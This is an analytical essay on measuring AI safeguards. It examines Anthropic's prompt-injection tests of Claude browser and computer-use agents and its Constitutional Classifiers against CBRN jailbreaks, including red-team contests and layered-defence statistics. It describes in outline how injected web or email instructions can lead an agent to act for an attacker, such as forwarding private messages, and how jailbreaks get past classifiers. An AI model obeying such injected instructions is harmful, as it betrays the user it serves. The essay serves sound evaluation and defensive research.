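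## A new model and new safeguards at once: Anthropic's browser agent

Sepsis researchers could hardly bring back the usual care of 2001 for a new comparison, but a software company can keep old versions of a model and its safeguards and run them in any pairing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in November 2025 for a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms for a user.

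In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI agent in material the agent reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. If the agent follows them, it acts for the attacker, for example by forwarding the user's private messages.

Anthropic tested four models under three conditions: no safeguards, old safeguards and improved safeguards. "Safeguards" is Anthropic's word for mitigations around the model. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are its small, medium and large models, and the number in a model's name is its generation.

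| Attack success rate, as a share of the attacks each model encountered | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4** | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| **Sonnet 4.5** | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| **Haiku 4.5** | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| **Opus 4.5** | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each rate comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The attacker, an automated system that tries and combines known techniques, had 100 attempts in each web environment.

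### Dividing the credit

The rate falls by 9.3 points, from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones. The grid also includes the two intermediate combinations, Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards and Opus 4.5 with the old ones. As with the invented figures for refusal training and a classifier, how much of the drop is attributed to each change depends on which change comes first.

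| Order of the changes | Credit to the new model | Credit to the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Model first** | 3.1 points (10.7% → 7.6%) | 6.2 points (7.6% → 1.4%) |
| **Safeguards first** | 0.6 points (2.0% → 1.4%) | 8.7 points (10.7% → 2.0%) |

The safeguards get two thirds of the credit if the model changes first and 94% if the safeguards change first. A firm that runs Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards would gain 6.2 points on this test by improving them. A firm that has the improved safeguards would gain only 0.6 points by replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5, which is small enough to be chance.

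The order of the two changes hardly matters when their effects are measured as ratios. With the improved safeguards, 19% as many attacks succeeded as with the old ones on Sonnet 4 (2.0/10.7), and 18% as many on Opus 4.5 (1.4/7.6). With Opus 4.5, 71% as many attacks succeeded as with Sonnet 4 under the old safeguards, and 70% as many under the improved ones. One could therefore fairly say, without specifying an order, that the safeguards cut successful attacks by about four fifths and the model cut them by about three tenths.

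That result depends partly on the grader. In its system card for Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, Anthropic explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each attack had worked, and that this grader may produce false positives but misses almost no successful attacks. If it wrongly counted one attempt in a hundred as a success for each combination of model and safeguards, the true rates would be about 9.7% and 1.0% for Sonnet 4, and 6.6% and 0.4% for Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards would then let through 10% as many attacks as the old ones on Sonnet 4 but only 6% as many on Opus 4.5, while the percentage-point reductions would stay the same.

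In the November grid, the new safeguards helped whether the model or the safeguards were changed first. A later comparison shows that a bundle can improve even when one of its components gets worse. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 states that this model with new safeguards outperforms Opus 4.5 with the previous ones. This holds in the card's browser test, where 0.08% of attempts succeeded against the new pairing and 0.21% against the old. But the card also reports that 0.03% succeeded against Opus 4.6 with the previous safeguards and 0.40% against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. The change of safeguards therefore raised the success rate by 0.05 percentage points with Opus 4.6 and 0.19 with Opus 4.5, and the better model more than offset the increase.

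Out of 389 test scenarios, the number in which at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 rose from four to six with the new safeguards, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic also had a good reason for the change, since the new safeguards produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic and caused less delay. But someone who read only the sentence about the two pairings would probably conclude that the new safeguards block more attacks.

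### Did the old safeguards protect Opus 4.5?

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without the old safeguards and 7.6% with them. If every attempt were independent and each condition had 3,200 attempts, the standard error of this 0.4-point reduction would be about 0.67 points, and its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.9 to 1.7 points. With 2,200 attempts, the interval would be wider. The data are compatible both with the old safeguards having no effect for this model and with their preventing a fifth of the successful attacks.

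However, the attempts are not independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts in one environment faces the same page layout, task and target each time, and an adaptive attacker also learns from its failures. The attempts are therefore clustered, like the households in the Bangladesh trial. Statisticians usually adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per cluster and ρ measures how alike results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different clusters) to 1 (identical). With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the design effect is about 6, so 3,200 attempts give about as much information as 540 independent ones. The interval for the 0.4-point difference then runs from roughly −2.8 to 3.6.

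A different test shows how strong the clustering can be. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports attacks on the model while it operates a computer through the screen, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and no safeguards, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 15, came from a single scenario, so they shouldn't be treated as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

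Clustering matters more for some of the other differences in the November grid. With the old safeguards, Sonnet 4 went from 13.8% to 10.7%. That drop looks well beyond chance if the attempts are independent, but a ρ of 0.03 would make it inconclusive. The 6.2-point gain from the improved safeguards on Opus 4.5 would remain conclusive at any ρ below about 0.25.

If the same environments appear in both cells, analysts can recover some precision by comparing the two conditions within each environment, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. They would need the number of successes in each environment, not just the overall percentages.

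### What the improved safeguards consist of

The change from "old" to "improved" safeguards is itself a bundle. Anthropic improved the classifiers that scan web content for injected instructions and the intervention that guides the model after a classifier flags something. It also lists an improved system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a task) among the new safeguards.

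A rough model shows why the grid can't separate the classifier's effect from the warning's. If we ignore the system prompt, and the classifier detects a share d of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the warning makes Claude resist a share w of those detected, then the safeguards stop d × w of the attacks. For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards stopped 5% (8.0% → 7.6%) and the improved ones stopped about 83% (8.0% → 1.4%). Since neither share can exceed 1, both must now be at least about 83%. But the old 5% could have come from a classifier that missed nearly every attack, or from a good classifier whose warnings Claude mostly ignored. In the first case an engineer should work on detection, and in the second that work would have been wasted. Testing the old classifier with the new warning, and the new classifier with the old warning, would settle which it was.

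The warning works only if Claude reads it and acts on it, so a model that follows warnings more reliably will make the same classifier look better. This is a reason to expect the model and the safeguards to interact, even though the November ratios show hardly any interaction.

The rows of the grid are bundled too. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising and refusing injected instructions, but the grid can't isolate the effect of that training on Opus 4.5's lower rates, because Opus 4.5 also differs from Sonnet 4 in size and generation. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 both have a rate of 13.8%, so a newer generation doesn't automatically do better.

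### The August 2026 tests

Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August 2026 and opened it to all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). Anthropic reported new test results in its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the probes from November 2025. Attacks on the newer Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without safeguards. None succeeded with probes and an action classifier, which checks each step Claude is about to take against the user's request.

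These figures can't be compared directly with those of November 2025 to measure progress, because the test changed. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 8.0% to 17.6%, although it was the same model. Recent models had scored 0% on the original attacks, so Anthropic replaced those attacks with stronger ones from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The old grader was no longer available, so Anthropic moved to a more capable grading process with manual review of successful attacks, which yields fewer false positives. It also ran Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which had been off in November, because one of the newer models can't run without thinking.

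Of these changes, stronger attacks raise the rate and fewer false positives lower it. The effect of extended thinking varies even within Opus 4.5. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that it lowered the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.5 from 0.7% to 0.3% in coding but raised it from 5.06% to 6.40% in the browser. The 9.6-point rise is the net result of all the changes, and nobody can separate their effects without rerunning the tests one change at a time.

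The measured effect of the safeguards depended just as much on the test. There are three sets of results for Opus 4.5 with and without the November 2025 safeguards.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | No safeguards | Safeguards of November 2025 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2025, automated attacker** | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| **Opus 4.6 card, 389 newer scenarios** | 5.06% | 0.21% | 96% |
| **August 2026, red-teamers' attacks** | 17.6% | 16.7% | 5% |

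The sharp drop in the last row most likely happened because the probes had learned to detect known kinds of attack and the red-teamers found others. The August figure may also cover fewer components, because Anthropic says only that this condition ran with probes, whereas the November bundle included a better system prompt. Either way, the finding that the November safeguards stop 83% of attacks applied to only one attacker.

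Comparisons within the August test are safer. The rate falls by 17.6 points from Opus 4.5 alone to Opus 5 with both safeguard layers. Changing the model first attributes 13.8 points of that drop to the model and 3.8 to the safeguards. Calculating the split with the safeguards added first would require the rate for Opus 4.5 with probes and the action classifier, which the announcement doesn't give.

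Results for older models in other system cards give some idea of what it might be. They come from 129 browser environments with thinking enabled, and the rates are shares of attempts. Anthropic used an earlier set of safeguards in the Opus 4.8 system card, then repeated the test with newer safeguards in the Sonnet 5 card. The Opus 5 card gives the same figures for Opus 4.8 and describes the safeguards as probes plus an action classifier.

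| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Probes and action classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6** | 50.7% | 23.6% | 1.16% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| **Mythos 5** | 29.7% | – | 0% |
| **Opus 5** | 3.70% | – | 0% |

On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the newer safeguards let through 2.3% and 0.3% of the attacks that succeed without them. If Opus 4.5 falls in that range, its missing cell is below half a percent. The safeguards would then account for more than 17 of the 17.6 points if they are changed first, compared with 3.8 if the model is changed first. This estimate is doubtful because it relies on results from other models, and those can differ widely. The earlier safeguards let through 47% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 4.6 but under 2% of those on Opus 4.8, so the constant ratio in the November grid does not hold generally. Testing Opus 4.5 directly would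 be much better than extrapolating.

The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model. In the article itself, The Decoder attributes the zero to the combination of model and software and points out that it holds only with both protective layers switched on. But the table shows that Mythos 5, which is about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5 without safeguards, also reached zero with them. On this test, the software provided nearly all the protection for several models, and Opus 5's own resistance wasn't needed to reach zero.

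That resistance still matters where safeguards are absent or weak. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, doubts that safeguards close the gap left by a less robust model, since safeguards are a patch added at deployment. The critique seems right for computer use, where attacks succeeded in 5.11% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 with safeguards, but in only 0.46% against its predecessor, Opus 4.7, without any. But in the browser, the same generation of safeguards brought the rate for Opus 4.8 down to 0.5%, well below the 4.2% for Opus 4.7 with safeguards.

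The browser results also don't separate the effects of the two layers. Anthropic writes that the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both independently. Acting at different points makes independent failure plausible but doesn't establish it. An injected instruction that closely resembles the user's own request might get past both, because it looks harmless when it arrives and the resulting action looks like what the user wanted. Testing for independence requires running each layer without the other, against attacks strong enough that some still succeed. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, so these results can't show whether the layers fail independently, and the true share of such scenarios open to attack could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also found that 0.3% of attacks succeeded against another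 new model, Fable 5, with both layers on.

### Attacks that never reach the model

Both browser reports count only the attacks that the model encounters. If Claude finishes its task without opening the poisoned email, that attack counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Anthropic explains that models with different capabilities may navigate an environment differently and so encounter different numbers of injections. This concern is reasonable, because a model that failed to find the inbox would otherwise look very secure.

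The model's behaviour determines which attacks it meets. In an invented example, testers plant 1,000 attacks for each of two models. The first model opens nearly everything, meets 900 attacks and obeys 90, a rate of 10%. The second leaves suspicious sites early, so it meets only 300 attacks, mostly well-disguised ones, and obeys 45, a rate of 15%. The second model is worse by the published measure, yet its users suffer half as many successful attacks. Assigning the environments at random wouldn't help, because the models' behaviour filters the attacks after assignment, and does so differently for each model.

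The safeguards can affect the denominator too. An action classifier that stops Claude from opening a strange website also stops it from seeing any instructions on that site, so the rate may not count a successful block. Even the same model can therefore encounter different attacks in two conditions.

Anthropic notes that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than the other models, although those that did still succeeded at the highest rate. The announcement doesn't say how many fewer, so it is unclear how much this distorts the August comparison. If 70% of the planted attacks had reached Opus 4.5, its 17.6% success rate would fall to about 12% of all planted attacks. It would match Opus 5's 3.8% only if it had met about a fifth as many attacks as Opus 5, which seems unlikely. The ranking of the two models is therefore probably correct, but the size of the gap is less certain.

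Anthropic's more recent tests, for the Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cards, avoid this problem by using environments in which the model always views the attack, so the denominator no longer depends on how a model behaves. However, these tests give a model no credit for staying away from dangerous pages. Reporting successes per planted attack alongside successes per encountered attack would show readers both how often a model avoids attacks and how often it resists the ones it encounters.

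### One attempt or two hundred

The estimand also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports attacks on that model during computer use with extended thinking.

| Opus 4.6, computer use | No safeguards | With safeguards | Points removed | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts that succeed** | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 | 46% |
| **Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts** | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 27% |

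Against the persistent attacker, the safeguards look more effective in percentage points but less effective in relative terms. This is because the upper row counts successful attempts, while the lower row counts scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Blocking half of the attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can try 200 times, since one success is enough. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance, 200 attempts would almost always include at least one success. The actual figure is 57.1% because every attempt fails in some scenarios, which is the clustering problem again. The safeguards reduce the figure in the lower row by blocking every attempt in some scenarios.

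The same pattern appears even when the safeguards don't change. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance that at least one attack succeeded rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

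Counting scenarios also means that a small change can move the results a lot. In the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards cut the rate for single attacks on Sonnet 4.5 during computer use from 28.4% to 18.9% (without extended thinking), yet the rate over 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. This rise does not show that safeguards help an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic explains a similar rise for Opus 4.8 in a footnote, which says that with 14 test cases the rate can move only in steps of 7.1 points, and that one case had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

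### Rivals with unknown safeguards

Comparisons between companies add a difference that testers can't control. The Opus 5 card includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other companies' models through their public endpoints (the services outside developers use to reach a model), which "may or may not include additional safeguards". An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

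This compares a bare model with what may be a whole system, whereas a researcher would want to compare bare models and a customer would want to compare the products as sold. The result is still useful because the imbalance puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. If safeguards never make attacks easier, GPT-5.6 Sol without its endpoint safeguards would do no better than 20.0%, and Opus 5 with its own would do no worse than 2.0%. Apart from sampling error, the gap on these attacks is therefore at least 18 points, whether both models are bare or both are protected. How much larger it is depends on which safeguards, if any, the rivals' endpoints include.

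A live contest in the Sonnet 5 card had the same imbalance. Red-teamers attacked the models without knowing their names. Anthropic ran its own models without safeguards, while competitors' models ran in their production configuration. The attack success rates were 0.19% for Sonnet 5, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Here too, any hidden safeguards on the competitors' models could only have narrowed Sonnet 5's lead.

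The ranking of the models would have been much harder to interpret if the rivals had come out ahead, because a lower rate for GPT-5.5 might have reflected either a more robust model or just a filter in front of it. The comparison is also uneven because Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the targets in the competition that supplied the benchmark's attacks. Those attacks are therefore unusually well suited to it, and Anthropic marks its result as not directly comparable.

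Other developers could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing results with their safeguards on and off. VentureBeat compared system cards early in 2026 and found such figures for Opus 4.6 but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic's tables can be criticized in detail largely because it published the individual results. Outside testers of the OpenAI and Google models have access only to the endpoint and usually can't switch off whatever runs behind it.

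## Classifiers added to a model that already refuses

A company can test a model with its own filters switched off, as Anthropic's researchers did with Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In their best-known result, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Both arms used the same model, already trained to refuse, so the drop measures what the classifiers add to that model.

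### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation of these classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers on each subject, and the researchers use them to train the classifiers to tell permitted content from forbidden content.

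An input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it. If it doesn't, the model starts to answer, and after every token (a word or part of a word) an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a threshold. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the cut came too late in 1.17% of attempts, after harmful information had already appeared.

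In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer alongside it, because some answers look harmless without the question. They also added a probe on the model's activations, which in the final system scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the system calls an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two scores, weighting the probe's slightly more, and blocks the exchange if the average is too high.

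In the 2025 design, an attack has to get past both classifiers because either can block it. In the 2026 design, any attack that the probe doesn't pass on to the second classifier gets through, however good that classifier is. Screening with the probe takes less computing than calculating the averaged score for all traffic and may avoid some false alarms, but it can't catch any additional attacks.

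### What the unguarded model already refused

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues built jailbreaks around ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the number of prompts as 10,000. The researchers sent them to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the jailbreak success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues describe the model without classifiers as "relying solely on harmlessness training", their term for training that includes refusals. The classifiers therefore lowered the success rate by 81.6 percentage points in a model that was already trained to refuse (r = 1 in the four-cell table).

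The researchers discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a "helpful-only" model, a version without training to refuse. The success rate against that model should therefore be close to 100%, and the gap of about 14 points between that and the r = 0 row is a rough estimate of the effect of refusal training by itself. It is rough because the final grading had extra steps that may have rejected some answers the prompt filter accepted.

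The missing condition is a helpful-only model with classifiers. Its attack success rate can be bounded if refusal training doesn't change the answers that the classifiers read. The model answers and the classifiers miss 4.4% of all attempts. The model refuses another 14%, and the classifiers alone might miss anywhere from none to all of these. The missing success rate is therefore between 4.4% and 18.4%, so the classifiers alone would lower the rate by 81.6 to 95.6 percentage points. Mistaking the effect of adding classifiers to a model that already refuses for the effect of classifiers alone, or of the whole bundle, would produce an error of at most 14 points in this test. The error is small because the researchers had selected attacks that refusal training rarely stops. It could be far larger with plainly worded harmful requests, which the model would usually refuse even without classifiers.

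Sharma and colleagues also added the components one at a time, testing each stage on a random tenth of the prompts that human testers had written. The attack success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model and 14% for the refusal-trained one. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

Refusal training appears to contribute very little in these figures, possibly because the testers wrote their prompts to beat a system with every layer. Sharma and colleagues think the baseline is as low as 16% because testers changed the meaning of the questions to get them through, and a model is less likely to refuse a question toned down that far. Prompts written against the model alone might show quite a different split between the effects of refusal training and the classifiers.

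The output classifier's measured effect of 1.5 points depends on its being added last. If adding a layer never makes an attack easier, its effect without the input classifier could be anywhere from 1.5 to 13.5 points. One more run on the same prompts, with only the output classifier added, would have measured that effect.

### Different versions for robustness and over-refusal

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack the system, of whom about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten CBRN questions and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives.

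The system they attacked was a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The later system, used in the automated test, increased over-refusal by only 0.38 percentage points. A third version lies between the two.

| Version in the 2025 paper | Classifiers built from | Subject | Test | Result | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | People attacking it directly | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
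| Improved prototype | Claude 3.5 Haiku | CBRN | Replay of prompts written against the prototype | Lower attack success rate than the prototype | About 1.74% |
| Automated-test system | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons | Synthetic jailbreaks | 4.4% succeed | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

The finding of no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours and the finding of 0.38% more refusals therefore come from different systems. Between the two tests, the researchers changed the constitution, the training data, the underlying model and the thresholds. The change in thresholds is enough on its own to make combining the results invalid, because a system that blocks nearly half of all conversations will also block many attacks that a more permissive one lets through.

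The improved prototype provides some of the missing evidence, since it did better than the prototype on the same prompts with far fewer refusals. But Sharma and colleagues caution that nobody had written those prompts to attack the improved version. Replaying old attacks shows whether a new system stops them, but gives little indication of how long a person would need to find new ones.

A public demonstration in February 2025 gives more direct evidence. Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system that covered chemical weapons, and the 339 people who cleared at least one level spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four cleared all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. The demonstration gave participants an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Even so, the outcome differed from that of the prototype's test, which was about as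 long.

The 0.38-point increase in over-refusal comes to 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations, and Anthropic calls it statistically insignificant. But if both arms used the same conversations and the same answers, the classifiers could only add refusals. All 19 extra refusals would then be caused by the classifiers, and the 95% interval for the increase would be about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

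### What the 2026 comparison separates

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, the first of which is their own implementation of the older design. They count high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Model it protects | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
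|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

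The vulnerability rate falls from row to row, but the counts are tiny. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. The equivalent chance for the single exchange classifier against the oldest system is about 25%. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the chance falls to between 4% and 5%. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one skilled attacker sends thousands of them, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Overall, the results are moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are better, and almost no evidence about which step helped.

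Each step also changes several things at once. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, but it is also larger than the output classifier it replaced, and the system protects a different version of Claude. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading rubrics, and changed the payments, with more for universal attacks and less for those that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so the lower payment may have discouraged people from reporting some of these vulnerabilities. The sample questions probably made attacks easier, and the net effect of the changes is unknown.

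Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 hardly matters, because the 2025 work showed that classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. But that finding comes from testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts written to beat its classifiers. In Anthropic's browser tests, unprotected Claude models differed more than tenfold in how vulnerable they were to prompt injection. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, but it seems risky to assume that the model hardly matters.

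Savings in compute are easier to attribute to individual changes. The third system uses 5.4 times less compute than the second. Its updated larger classifier alone accounts for a factor of three, which leaves about 1.8 for the two-stage arrangement and any remaining optimisations. Using a probe for the first stage reduces compute about eightfold further.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87% drop in refusals compared with the original system. That figure compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025 on a different model and a different sample. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and compared the two, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. The announcement also compares the old computing overhead of 23.7% with roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus is a larger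 model than Sonnet, so a classifier that uses the same amount of compute adds a smaller percentage to it. The relative figures in the table confirm that the new system uses less compute, but the two overhead percentages have different denominators because they are relative to different models.

The clearest component tests in the 2026 paper use fixed data. Cunningham and colleagues took about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never gone into classifier training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and changed one thing at a time:

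- Removing either of two training techniques made the probe worse, and removing both made it worst of all. One technique averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger it. The other concentrates training on the passages that the probe rates as most harmful.
- Reading fewer of the model's layers also hurt. With every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.
- The probe alone did better than the small external classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, built from Haiku 4.5.
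- Combining the probe with the larger classifier gave the lowest attack success rate. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which favours combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. A more serious limit is that the attacks were fixed, so nobody was adapting them to the probe. None of these tests removed the protected model's refusal training, so they can't show how the classifiers interact with it.

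### Why layers do not multiply

Adding the probe helped the larger classifier more than adding the small external classifier did. One reason may be that the probe was the better detector by itself. Cunningham and colleagues found another likely reason, which is that the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's were. Lower correlation helps because a second detector is most useful on the attacks that the first one misses.

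In the invented system, 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts get past the model's refusal training, and the classifier catches 60 of those, so 40 get through. If the two layers failed independently, the classifier would catch 95 of the 100 and only 5 would get through.

| Invented counts | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Model answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
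| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

A classifier's recall is the share of harmful prompts it catches. Here it is 95% on all harmful prompts but 60% on those that get past refusals. Only the second figure, the conditional recall, measures what the classifier adds to this model. If an engineer taught the classifier to catch the 10 prompts it misses in the top row, overall recall would rise to 96%, but just as many attacks would succeed because the model already refuses those prompts.

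This can happen without any direct link between the two layers. Suppose that 100 of the prompts are hard to recognise as harmful. Refusals miss 80 of these and the classifier independently misses half, so 40 get past both. Of the other 900 prompts, refusals miss 20 and the classifier misses none. The totals match the table, with 100 prompts past refusals, 50 past the classifier and 40 past both. The layers fail independently within each group, so the whole eightfold excess comes from some prompts being harder to recognise than others.

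Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the invented table, p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.05 and ρ is about 0.54, which gives 0.005 + 0.035 = 0.04. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when ρ is zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't eliminate it. In the table, the classifier still cuts successful attacks from 100 to 40.

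Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks on an AI agent's actions, run before the agent carries them out, miss the same harmful action. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time (29 actions). Each judge caught almost 90% of all the harmful actions but only about half of those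 the other missed. A list of fixed text-matching rules missed more on its own (13.4%), but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang also found that a layer's accuracy alone poorly predicts what it adds. An extra pack of rules lowered the rule list's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. The study included no attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matches, and the rules and judges may not remain nearly independent against such an attacker.

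Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around two small open models. They ran the same attack twice against an undefended model and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs in which harmful requests succeeded. No pair of safeguards showed a correlation clearly above that. Controlling for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association among pairs that didn't include the guard model, a separate classifier. Much of the overlap that testers see may therefore reflect the difficulty of the requests. However, each safeguard in this part of the study faced prompts written specifically for it, so the correlation can't be used directly in the formula for a shared input.

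The Anthropic test produces two figures of about 95% that are easy to confuse. The guarded system stopped 95.6% of all the jailbreaks (100 − 4.4). The classifiers' conditional recall, the share they stopped of the jailbreaks that had got past the model, was 94.9% (81.6 of 86). The two figures are close because the model alone stopped only 14% of the jailbreaks. In the invented table, the same two quantities are 96% and 60%. Anthropic's 2026 announcement correctly describes the classifiers as blocking 95% of attacks that might otherwise bypass the model's safety training.

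### Comparing classifiers at equal over-refusal

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and its developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. One classifier can therefore look better than another only because its threshold is lower. In another invented example, two classifiers screen the 100 harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

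| Invented catches, out of 100 | Blocking 0.1% of harmless traffic | Blocking 1% of harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 80 |
| Classifier B | 50 | 70 |

A is better at either setting. But if A's developer reports 60 and B's developer reports 70, B appears to be ahead, and readers can see only from the over-refusal rates that B blocks ten times as many harmless conversations. The same problem affects an add-on comparison when engineers retrain a classifier and move its threshold at the same time, because the gain then combines better detection with greater strictness.

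Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by fixing limits on false positives and choosing the thresholds that caught the most attacks within them. Cunningham and colleagues used the common rate of 0.1% on WildChat in their tests on fixed data. But classifiers with equal over-refusal on one kind of traffic can still differ on another. At the same WildChat rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. The GPQA figure is probably more relevant to a university chemistry department.

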